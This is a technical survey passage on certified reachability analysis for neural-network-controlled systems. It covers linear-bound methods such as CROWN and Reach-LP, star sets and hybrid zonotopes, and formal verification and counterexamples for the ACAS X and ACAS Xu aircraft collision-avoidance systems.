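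*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at points spread across the interval. On the same interval, the interpolant's largest error is 0.031 at degree 4, 0.0018 at degree 8 and 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at degree 32. The method adds a guaranteed error bound to this polynomial and leaves the rest of the polynomial zonotope computation unchanged. Chebyshev interpolation can cover an interval of any width, but wider intervals need higher degrees.

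Replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials can turn an inconclusive result into a proof. One test used an oscillator whose damping term was y/(1 + x²). Both variables had to stay between −3.2 and 3.2 for 100 steps and end between −0.5 and 0.5. With degree-4 polynomials, the Taylor version lost its enclosure at step 17, while the Chebyshev version proved both requirements. Across the systems with non-polynomial dynamics, the Chebyshev version handled initial sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor version could. The largest gain was for a system with a neural network controller.

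Splitting the initial set can achieve some of the same gains. On the damped oscillator, with an initial set near the limit of the Chebyshev method, the Taylor version succeeded after the set was split in two, but took twice the computing time. On several published benchmarks with their usual initial sets, the two versions agreed to eight significant digits. They gave identical results for the Van der Pol oscillator because its dynamics are already polynomial and need no polynomial approximation.

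The proofs also cover only the discrete-time formula that a simulator uses to advance the state. A proof for the continuous system would have to bound that formula's error and enclose the states between steps.

More accurate polynomials eventually stop helping, because the method still stores its accumulated remainders in a box. In a system whose damping depended on a sigmoid, Xie and Alanwar found that the true reachable sets never grew wider than about 1 and eventually shrank to a point. Yet both versions failed on large enough initial sets, even with polynomials of degree 8 and above. Once the box reached a width of about 1, enclosing the remainders again at each step made the box grow without limit.

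## A neural network in the loop: bounding the controller and the plant together

A neural network controller can make an over-approximation grow without limit even when the plant is linear and has a single state variable. Suppose the next state is x⁺ = x + u, where x is the current state and u is the action, and a network computes u = −0.5x. Every step then halves the state. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step and within about 0.001 of zero after ten.

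Most neural network verifiers analyse the network alone, taking a range of inputs and returning a range of outputs. For inputs from −1 to 1, the outputs here range from −0.5 to 0.5. A tool that passes only this range to the plant adds [−0.5, 0.5] to [−1, 1] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the bound is ±58, about 59,000 times as wide as the true range.

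The range of actions was exact in the first step, so a better network verifier would not have helped. To reach 1.5, the system would need the state 1 and the action 0.5 together, but the controller outputs 0.5 only when the state is −1. The analysis did not keep track of which action goes with which state. Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, describe the same weakness in early tools that estimated a controller's output range and then passed it to a separate tool for the plant. Each estimate could be tight by itself, but the combination became loose after a few control steps.

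### Bounding one unit

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs y = max(0, z). Two such units are enough for the controller above:

u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

When x is positive only the first unit contributes, and when x is negative only the second does. In both cases the result is −0.5x.

The simplest way to bound a network is to carry an interval through every operation. If z lies between l and h, then y lies between max(0, l) and max(0, h). A unit whose input cannot change sign is linear over the whole range, so only unstable units, whose input can take either sign, need to be approximated. Both units in the example are unstable, with outputs between 0 and 1. In deeper networks the intervals usually become much too wide, because this method treats units that share the same inputs as if they varied independently.

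The triangle relaxation keeps a link between a unit's input and its output. It replaces the bent graph of the ReLU function by the smallest convex region that contains it:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

For l = −1 and h = 1, the upper edge is y = 0.5z + 0.5, and the corners of the triangle are (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle includes every value from 0 to 0.5. A linear program can combine the triangles of all the units and find the largest output they permit.

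CROWN, a verification method from 2018, avoids the linear program by keeping one line above the graph and one below it. The lower line gives the bound y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN starts at the network's output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line for units with positive weights and the lower line for those with negative weights.

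In the example, the first unit has weight −0.5, so its lower line αx applies. The second has weight 0.5 and input −x, so its upper line −0.5x + 0.5 applies. Together they give

u ≤ −0.5αx + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = −(0.25 + 0.5α)x + 0.25

With α = 1, the bound is u ≤ −0.75x + 0.25. By symmetry, u ≥ −0.75x − 0.25.

### Keeping the state in the formula

These bounds have the form a·x + b, so they still contain the state, and a tool can add them to the plant before looking for extremes:

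x⁺ = x + u ≤ 0.25x + 0.25

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.5. The lower bound gives −0.5 in the same way, so the enclosure is exact. Repeating the calculation on the smaller interval halves it again, and after ten steps the tool's bound is ±0.001.

The upper line is a worse bound on the action alone than the interval is. At x = −1 it allows an action of 1, twice the true maximum. It works better in the loop because it allows a large action only when the state is very negative, and the two largely cancel.

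For a general slope α, the largest next state the bounds allow is 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0.5, the interval shrinks to three quarters of its width at each step, which leaves ±0.056 after ten steps. With α = 0, it never shrinks. Later versions of CROWN therefore search for good slopes. One of them, α,β-CROWN, also splits inconclusive problems into cases, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using it in control. In this example, a single split at x = 0 would be enough, because both units are stable on each side and the bounds are exact for every α.

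### The double integrator

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, turned this idea into a method called Reach-LP. It handles plants of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c with bounded noise. Starting from the current set of states, it computes each face of the next set in four steps:

1. CROWN bounds each action above and below by linear functions of the state.
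2. For each action, the method picks whichever bound pushes the face further out. The sign of the action's effect in that direction decides which one.
3. Substituting these bounds into the plant gives one linear function of the current state, m·x + n.
4. The method maximises this function over the current set and places the face there.

If the current set is a polytope, the last step is a linear program. If it is a box with centre x̄ and half-widths εᵢ, the maximum is m·x̄ + n + Σ|mᵢ|εᵢ. In one test, this formula cut the run time from 0.229 to 0.017 seconds and gave the same sets.

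The main test was the double integrator, a cart with position p and velocity v that a force u pushes along a line. With steps of one second, it obeys

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u,  v⁺ = v + u

Everett and colleagues controlled the cart with a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead before each action. They recorded 2,420 pairs of states and actions and used them to train a network, with two hidden layers of five units each, to imitate the controller. They compared several methods of bounding the states the cart could reach in five steps under the network's control. They measured each method's error as the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one.

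| Method | Controller and plant | Pieces of the initial set | Run time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Bounded separately | 1 | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| Reach-LP | Bounded together, linear bounds | 1 | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | Bounded together, linear bounds | 16 | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | Bounded together, quadratic constraints | 1 | 42.6 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | Bounded together, quadratic constraints | 16 | 670 s | 12 |

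CL-CROWN and Reach-LP relax the network in the same way, but Reach-LP keeps the state in the formula, which reduced the error about 400-fold and took no extra time. Another method that, like CL-CROWN, separated the controller from the plant used more computation to bound the network's output range and still had an error of 70,218.

Reach-SDP, an earlier method, describes the network by quadratic constraints and solves a semidefinite program. On an undivided initial set, it is about eight times more accurate than Reach-LP but takes 2,500 times as long. Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces makes Reach-LP more accurate than undivided Reach-SDP, and it is still about 160 times faster. Splitting helps because a smaller input range leaves fewer units unstable and shrinks the triangles of those that remain unstable.

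Even an error of 34 means the computed set is about six times too wide in each direction. The true error is somewhat smaller, because simulated states never fill the whole reachable set.

Run time grows in proportion to the number of pieces, so partitioning adds little time with two state variables but a lot with six. Everett and colleagues also describe a greedy alternative to a uniform grid, which repeatedly halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. The greedy method is not always better. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) compares the two on the double integrator. The uniform version of Reach-LP took 0.21 seconds and produced a final set of size 0.15, while the greedy version took 0.91 seconds and produced one of size 0.53.

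Linear bounds also scale well to deeper networks and larger plants. For a controller with ten hidden layers of five units, Reach-SDP needed more than 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than 0.75. A 270-variable model of a space station module took about 25 seconds. For a six-variable drone with sensor noise and disturbances, Reach-LP computed twelve steps in 0.11 seconds. This drone model is much simpler than the twelve-variable benchmark because it moves the nonlinear terms into the control inputs, leaving a linear plant. For an oscillator with a cubic term, the method needed a further relaxation for the plant, and its bounds were relatively loose.

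Actuators have limits, so the network's action is cut off at a minimum and a maximum. This is equivalent to adding two ReLU layers to the network. These layers reproduce the cut-off exactly for any single input, but over a range of inputs the method has to relax them as well.

Linear bounds are now fast enough to use while a machine is running. The planner in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to bound the error of linearising a neural network model of the plant. It then chooses actions that keep the whole tube of possible trajectories within the constraints. On nonlinear and neural models with up to 168 state variables, it updated its plan up to 67 times a second. The tube surrounds one planned trajectory, so the guarantee covers much less than a proof for a large set of initial states.

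### Dependence lost between steps

Reach-LP preserves the link between state and action within a step. When it encloses the result in a box, it still loses the links between the state variables. The double integrator shows how much this can matter, even with a linear controller that needs no relaxation. Under the control law u = −p − 1.5v, the closed loop is

p⁺ = 0.5p + 0.25v,  v⁺ = −p − 0.5v

The second expression is −2 times the first, so after one step every state satisfies v = −2p. Substituting this into the same formulas gives p⁺ = 0 and v⁺ = 0, so every trajectory reaches the origin in two steps.

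Let p and v both start between −1 and 1, and enclose the result in a box after each step. The first box has p within ±0.75 and v within ±1.5. It contains points that violate v = −2p, such as (0.75, 1.5). The next step gives p within ±(0.375 + 0.375) and v within ±(0.75 + 0.75), which is the same box, so it never gets smaller however many steps the tool takes. If the tool combines the two steps into one formula before bounding the result, all the terms cancel, leaving only the origin.

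Recursive, or concrete, analysis goes one step at a time. One-shot, or symbolic, analysis treats several steps as one problem by chaining t copies of the controller and plant and bounding the last state directly from the initial set, so each query takes longer.

One-shot analysis can, surprisingly, give looser bounds than going step by step, as Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022) found in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*. They trained a ReLU network to imitate a two-variable oscillator and bounded its states with two variants of linear bounds. One-shot analysis was tighter when they substituted the bounds backwards from the output, as CROWN does, but looser when they pushed linear bounds forwards from the input.

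Chen and colleagues then proved that one-shot analysis is never looser than step-by-step analysis for a class of verifiers they call separable. Such a verifier bounds the output by solving an optimisation problem in which each operation in the network has its own independent constraints. The step-by-step problem allows every sequence of values that the one-shot problem allows. It also allows sequences whose second step starts from a point in the intermediate enclosure that the first step could not have produced, so its maximum is at least as large. The class includes exact integer programming, linear programs built on the triangle relaxation, and backward linear bounds. Chen and colleagues could not find a separable problem corresponding to forward propagation, the variant in their counterexample.

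### Choosing how many steps to combine

With exact methods, solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps combined. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent an unstable ReLU unit exactly by using a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If one step needs m of these variables, n steps need nm, and the worst-case time grows as 2^(nm). If all 50 units of the pendulum's controller were unstable, two steps would allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers can usually rule out most combinations without examining them, but the growth still limits how many steps a single query can cover.

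Tools therefore often mix short and long queries, and until recently their users chose the mix by hand. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automated the choice. The user sets a time budget, and the algorithm works in two phases. In the search phase, it bounds the state one step ahead, then two, then three, and so on, each time directly from the initial set. It stops when it estimates that a longer query would leave too little time to finish. In the jump phase, it repeats queries of the longest length it reached, each starting from the last set it computed.

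Suppose the horizon is 20 steps and the search phase reaches step 4. The algorithm then jumps from step 4 to 8, 12, 16 and 20. Only four intermediate boxes contribute to the final error, whereas a step-by-step analysis would use 19. The early sets are also the most accurate, which matters because early errors have the most time to grow.

The time estimate assumes that a query twice as long takes twice the time. This can be badly wrong, so the algorithm stays within the time budget only approximately. More time usually improves the result, but a short query from a tight set can be better than a long query from a loose one.

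Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on four problems: a pendulum whose network has two layers of 25 units, a cart with a rotating weight, and a car with a controller of 100 units and then one of 200. The underlying method handles these nonlinear plants by rewriting their equations as combinations of one-variable functions. It encloses each function between piecewise linear bounds, which fit into the same integer program as the network. On a laptop, the algorithm reached a similar error to hand-tuned schedules in 20 to 70% less time.

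Long queries can also be made smaller. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses a graph of how variables depend on one another across the steps to leave unneeded parts out of each integer program. Backward analysis, which looks for the starting states that lead to a given target set, involves a similar compromise. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) compares a fast step-by-step algorithm, a slower one that adds constraints across steps, and a hybrid of the two on the double integrator. The hybrid falls between the others in both final error and computing time.

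Simulation offers another way to avoid losing dependence, because each run follows the real sequence of states and actions. DeepNNC, the tool that Zhang, Ruan and Xu developed, treats each state variable at a given time as an unknown function of the starting state and searches for its minimum and maximum. Between two simulated starts a distance d apart with results φ₁ and φ₂, the function cannot fall below

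(φ₁ + φ₂)/2 − Ld/2

if L is a valid Lipschitz constant. The tool adds simulations where this limit is lowest until the remaining gap is small enough. On one benchmark with a ReLU controller it took 0.62 seconds, while two tools based on Taylor models took 26 and 42.

DeepNNC, however, estimates L from simulations instead of deriving it from the equations. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring simulations and multiplies it by a safety factor above 1. If the function has a steep, narrow dip between the simulated starts, the estimate can be too low and the reported range too small. The result is therefore a proof only if the engineer has another reason to trust L. The search is also nested, with one level for each uncertain variable, so the number of simulations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

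### Star sets and hybrid zonotopes

For a linear plant with a ReLU controller, a tool can avoid approximation altogether. Every unstable unit divides the current set in two, and on each side the unit is linear. A star set is a convenient way to store the pieces. Like a zonotope, it has a centre and generators, but its factors may satisfy any list of linear inequalities:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + α_p v_p : Pα ≤ q }

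Cutting a star set along z = 0 only adds an inequality to the list, so the result is another star set. The state and the action are both functions of the same factors α, so the tool also keeps track of which action goes with which state. In the opening example, it cuts the interval from −1 to 1 at zero. After one step the halves become [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], and neither needs cutting again.

Most networks are harder to analyze because each unstable unit can double the number of pieces, so 30 of them can produce a billion. Zhang, Ruan and Xu note that NNV, a tool that uses star sets among other shapes, computes exact reachable sets for linear plants but over-approximates them for nonlinear ones.

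A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one object. It has continuous factors between −1 and 1, binary factors that equal −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect them. Each combination of binary values selects one piece. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) showed that this form can represent a feed-forward ReLU network exactly.

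Each unstable unit adds one binary factor, four ordinary factors and three equations. Thirty such units add 30 binary factors, 120 ordinary ones and 90 equations, whereas star sets might need a billion pieces. However, checking the set against the unsafe states requires solving a mixed-integer program, which in the worst case still has to go through every combination of binary values.

The latest version of the method covers recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Their actions depend on earlier states as well as the current one, so a tool has to track how the memory and the state vary together. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this by storing starting states paired with the states they lead to after t steps. Restricting the starting states gives the forward reachable set, and restricting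 the later states to an unsafe region gives the exact set of starting states that lead there.

The user can limit the number of binary factors. The method ranks unstable units by the area of their triangles, −lh/2 for inputs from l to h, keeps the highest-ranked ones exact, and relaxes the rest. A unit with inputs from −1 to 1 has an area of 0.5, while one with inputs from −0.1 to 2 has an area of 0.1, so the method would relax the second unit before the first. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact.

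The 2026 test used two carts joined by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units approximated the carts, and another with eight approximated their controller. The number of unstable units rose from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, which allows at most 512 pieces. The quadrotor controller from the yearly competition has 192 units and acts 50 times during a flight, so an exact analysis could involve up to 9,600 unstable units. The proof for the carts also covers only the network that approximates them, not the equations it learned from.

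### A tighter relaxation

If exact sets are too large, a tool can look for a relaxation that loses less than the triangle. For each unit, let p = y and q = y − z. The ReLU function is then equivalent to three conditions:

p ≥ 0,  q ≥ 0,  pq = 0

Only the product pq is nonlinear. A semidefinite relaxation creates a new variable for each product of two quantities in the network and arranges these variables in a matrix. The condition pq = 0 then sets one entry to zero. A matrix whose entries are actual products has a special form that is hard to enforce, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

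The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every matrix entry to be non-negative, because p, q and the other quantities in the matrix are non-negative and so are their products. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested this relaxation on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten units, and its bound matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. On wider and deeper networks, the standard semidefinite bounds became steadily looser, while the doubly non-negative bounds stayed within 0.0001 of the exact answer in most cases.

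The matrix makes larger networks difficult to handle because its number of entries grows with the square of the number of units. A standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with eleven hidden layers of eleven units. The new method writes the matrix as the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose, so the number of unknowns grows only in proportion to the number of units.

This shortcut makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. If that minimum is too high, it overstates the safety margin, which is dangerous in a safety proof. The method therefore tries to certify that the solution is optimal for the full relaxation. In the tests it never certified a wrong solution, and the solver found the optimal one in 84 to 100% of cases, depending on the network's size. But the search for a certificate is itself a semidefinite program as large as the original,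 so the complete procedure doesn't yet scale. The networks were also random and tested outside a control loop, so the results don't show how tight the bounds would be for a trained controller in a loop of many steps.

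## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking every encounter in a model

The proofs described so far start from a limited initial set, such as the quadrotor's cube, and follow it forward in time. But a collision-avoidance system for aircraft has to handle encounters from every direction and at a wide range of speeds. Researchers have therefore tried either proving that the aircraft can never leave certain safe regions or working backwards from collisions.

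### A table of advisories

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, whose design dates from the 1970s. It advises the pilot when other safeguards have failed to keep two aircraft apart. Its main purpose is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it became an international standard in 2022. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. An FAA status report (2026) dates the ACAS Xu standard to December 2020 and the related FAA equipment order to February 2026.

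Both versions choose advisories from a table of scores. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They attach a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, because needless alerts distract pilots. Dynamic programming then gives every action a in every state s the score

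Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability of moving to s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The system picks the action with the highest score. If the penalties were 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory (invented numbers), it would stay silent unless the advisory cut the probability of a collision by more than 0.1 percentage points. The design therefore accepts some risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

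The table for ACAS Xu's turns has 120 million grid points with five scores each, and takes up more than two gigabytes even after heavy thinning. Older certified avionics can hold roughly 120 megabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) proposed replacing the table with neural networks that fit in 2.4 megabytes. A single large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and range of times until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

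In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ with the first set of small networks. After two improvements to the training, the networks' probability fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴, or about one encounter in 6,900.

### Where one advisory is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out where each advisory is safe and then compared the vertical version's table with the result, rather than simulating the table. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the pilot's own aircraft, the ownship, changes only its vertical speed.

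Take the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, a ≈ 8.04 ft/s², until the aircraft reaches that rate. If it is climbing at a lower rate v when the pilot responds, and v* is the target rate, the lowest path that complies with the advisory has the height

y(t) = vt + at²/2  until t = (v* − v)/a
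y(t) = v*t − (v* − v)²/(2a)  from then on

Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, c the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above the ownship. If the intruder is flying level, the advisory is safe when, at every time t ≥ 0,

|r − ct| > 500  or  h < y(t) − 100

Suppose the ownship is also level and the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart, closing head-on at 500 feet per second. They are within 500 feet horizontally from second 9 to second 11. At second 9 the lowest compliant path has gained 186 feet, so climbing is safe if the intruder is below the ownship or less than 86 feet above it. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, the gain is 61 feet, and the intruder has to start at least 39 feet below the ownship for the climb to be safe.

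The pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires in infinitely many ways, but all of them keep the ownship on or above the lowest path, so one formula covers them all. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine differential equations with discrete decisions. The formula refers to every future moment, which makes it awkward to evaluate billions of times. They therefore derived an equivalent set of inequalities by hand from the parabolas and straight lines that bound the region, and proved the equivalence. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety theorem to this explicit form.

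### Comparing the regions with the table

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 states, each a combination of position, velocity and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues compared the highest-scoring advisory in each state with the safe regions. They counted a state as a counterexample only if that advisory failed the test and another available advisory passed. With a three-second pilot delay, 2.3% of the states, about 15 billion, were counterexamples. The other 97.7% cannot all be counted as safe, because they include states where no advisory passed. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), a fuller account, restricts this test to the 196 billion states with no previous advisory in force. It again reports about 15 billion counterexamples, nearly 8% of those states.

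In one of these encounters, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, the ownship will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder when they meet. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot complies, the ownship levels off after gaining about 155 feet, and 22 seconds into the encounter the intruder passes only 67 feet below it.

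Jeannin and colleagues traced this case largely to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving the timing component. Simulation had independently exposed a similar case. Many other counterexamples were harmless in the full system, which often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The developers tolerate some of these cases because an earlier, stronger alert would disturb pilots unnecessarily.

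The safety test had assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of regions, in which a later advisory can still correct the first. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one counterexample, both aircraft are descending and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. An immediate climb would have prevented a near collision, but even the strongest later descent advisory can't, because the ownship is already descending almost as fast as that advisory requires.

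Even these states are not all dangerous, because the regions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, and the comparison leaves out corrections that the full system makes to the scores in flight. The comparison also leaves gaps between grid points, where ACAS X interpolates the scores. Suppose three advisories have scores of 10, 0 and 6 at one point and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between, the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the third advisory has the highest score there, although it doesn't at either grid point. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores, but because of these gaps Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification.

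### Sets that trajectories cannot leave

The region for the climb advisory is an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory leaves it once inside. After a second of compliant flight, the ownship is on or above the lowest path and climbing at least as fast as that path requires, so the condition still holds. The same argument applies to every later second. If an invariant set contains the whole initial set and no unsafe states, the system is safe for all time, and the proof has no steps in which error could build up.

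A barrier certificate proves the same thing with a function B of the state. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every state in the initial set.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- ∇B(x) · f(x) ≤ 0 for every state x.

The last expression is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory of x' = f(x). Since B starts at or below zero and never rises, the trajectory can't reach an unsafe state. In *Verification of Hybrid Systems*, Doyen, Frehse and colleagues (2018) class such certificates with logic-based verification rather than set-based reachability.

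For the frictionless oscillator x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁, take the initial square with centre (10, 0) and half-width 1. Its farthest corners satisfy x₁² + x₂² = 122, which suggests

B = x₁² + x₂² − 122

The rate of change of x₁² + x₂² is 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂x₁ = 0, so the position never exceeds √122 ≈ 11.05. This calculation replaces the step-by-step enclosure, whose boxes grew up to 535-fold in one revolution. But the disc does not show where on its circle the state is at a given moment, so we need a function that also depends on time to check a requirement with a deadline, such as the quadrotor's.

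The hard part is finding B. If 2x₂² replaces x₂², B's rate of change becomes −2x₁x₂, which is positive wherever position and velocity have opposite signs, so the proof fails even though the system is just as safe. A common approach is to choose a polynomial with unknown coefficients and search for suitable values by semidefinite programming. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, note that this can scale poorly because the programs have so many variables. A neural network controller makes the search harder because f then includes the network, and the third condition must hold for the network's output in every state.

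### Working backwards from a collision

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) applies backward reachability to the ACAS Xu networks. This method computes the states that can lead to an unsafe state. If none of them is a possible starting state, the system is safe. Encounters begin when the aircraft come within 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) of each other, and a near collision is defined as coming within 500 feet. A circle with the larger radius has nearly 15,000 times the area of one with the smaller, so working backward from near collisions leaves a much smaller region to divide up.

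The model makes several favourable assumptions. Sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The networks choose an advisory every second: no turn, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Between decisions the turn rate c is constant, and the ownship's velocity obeys

v_x' = −c·v_y,  v_y' = c·v_x

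These are linear equations for a rotation, so multiplying a set of states by e^(−A), where A is the matrix for the current turn rate, gives the exact set one second earlier.

The networks are not linear, but Bak and Tran avoided having to bound them. They divided the state space into cells and changed the controller so that it rounds the state to one representative value per cell before running the network. Each network then gives a single advisory throughout a cell, and running it once is enough to find out which. The algorithm has five steps:

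1. Take a cell of near-collision states and assume which advisory was in force during the last second.
2. Compute the exact set of states one second earlier under that advisory.
3. List the cells that this set overlaps. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the corresponding network once per cell.
4. Discard the parts of the set where the network's output differs from the advisory assumed in step 1. If a remaining cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can start there and end in a near collision, so report "unsafe".
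5. Otherwise repeat from step 2 with the remaining states and the advisory that selected the network. If no states remain, the original cell is safe.

The first attempt used position cells 500 feet wide, speed ranges of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. Four position cells cover the near-collision circle. Combining these with 11 speed ranges for the ownship, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, five advisories and two kinds of vertical motion gives 1,267,200 starting cells, which many processors can check independently.

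An "unsafe" result at first applies only to the controller with rounding. To test the original, Bak and Tran take one starting state from the set and simulate it without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, Bak and Tran halve the cell sizes one after another and search again. They prove that this process eventually either verifies the rounded controller or finds a real violation by the original. Verifying the rounded controller doesn't verify the original networks, so an operator relying on the proof would have to install the rounding too.

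### Confirmed collisions and a limited proof

The search usually found a failure within a minute, and the original networks failed from the same starting states. In one case, the networks command a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. In another, the intruder is approaching from behind and the ownship is already moving away from its path, but the networks command a turn that takes the ownship back into that path.

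A third failure takes 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next limited the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using smaller cells, they verified the rounded controller for all intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The result did not extend to much slower ownships, since the original networks failed at an ownship speed of 964.1 feet per second.

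Assuming perfect sensors and exact compliance makes the counterexamples more convincing, because noisy sensors or slow pilots can't explain the failures. The same assumptions weaken the safety proof, which does not cover a turning intruder or a late response. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot width of the danger zone in 0.42 seconds, possibly between two checks. Bak and Tran say that standard methods of enlarging the sets could cover the time between checks.

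Working backwards saved a great deal of computing time. An earlier study took 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, by following states forward at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran verified the larger ACAS Xu networks, with rounding, in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or at most about 2.2 processor-hours.

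### Why checking the networks was not enough

By then the ACAS Xu networks were already a standard test for neural network verifiers. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues mention about 50 safety-related properties that researchers had verified. One is that the network should not issue an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Another requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

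Each of these properties concerns a single decision. The 159-second failure involves more than 150 decisions, and whether the aircraft collide depends on how far each turn has moved them before the next one. A network can correctly order a turn whenever an intruder is ahead, yet reverse the turn's direction halfway through the manoeuvre. Knowing that a turn is required also doesn't help if its direction or timing is what creates the danger.

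A closed-loop check has to combine the network with the aircraft's motion. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues do this step by step, forwards in time. At each step, a network verifier called nnenum finds which advisories are possible for the current set of states, and a second tool, Verse, computes the next set of states under those advisories. Verse estimates from simulations how fast trajectories separate, and that estimate has only a probabilistic guarantee.

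### A low risk and a real counterexample

The estimate of one near collision in 6,900 encounters is an average over a chosen distribution of encounters. It implies that failures exist, but the simulated encounters included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, so it was unclear whether the networks or the difficult conditions caused the failures. Bak and Tran's counterexamples show failures in particular encounters and settle the cause in those cases, but they do not show how often such encounters occur.

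An average can also hide collisions that the system itself causes, as in the tail-chase failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 out of a million encounters would end in a near collision without the system, and 50 with it. The system cuts the risk by 95%, even if ten of those 50 encounters would have ended safely without it.

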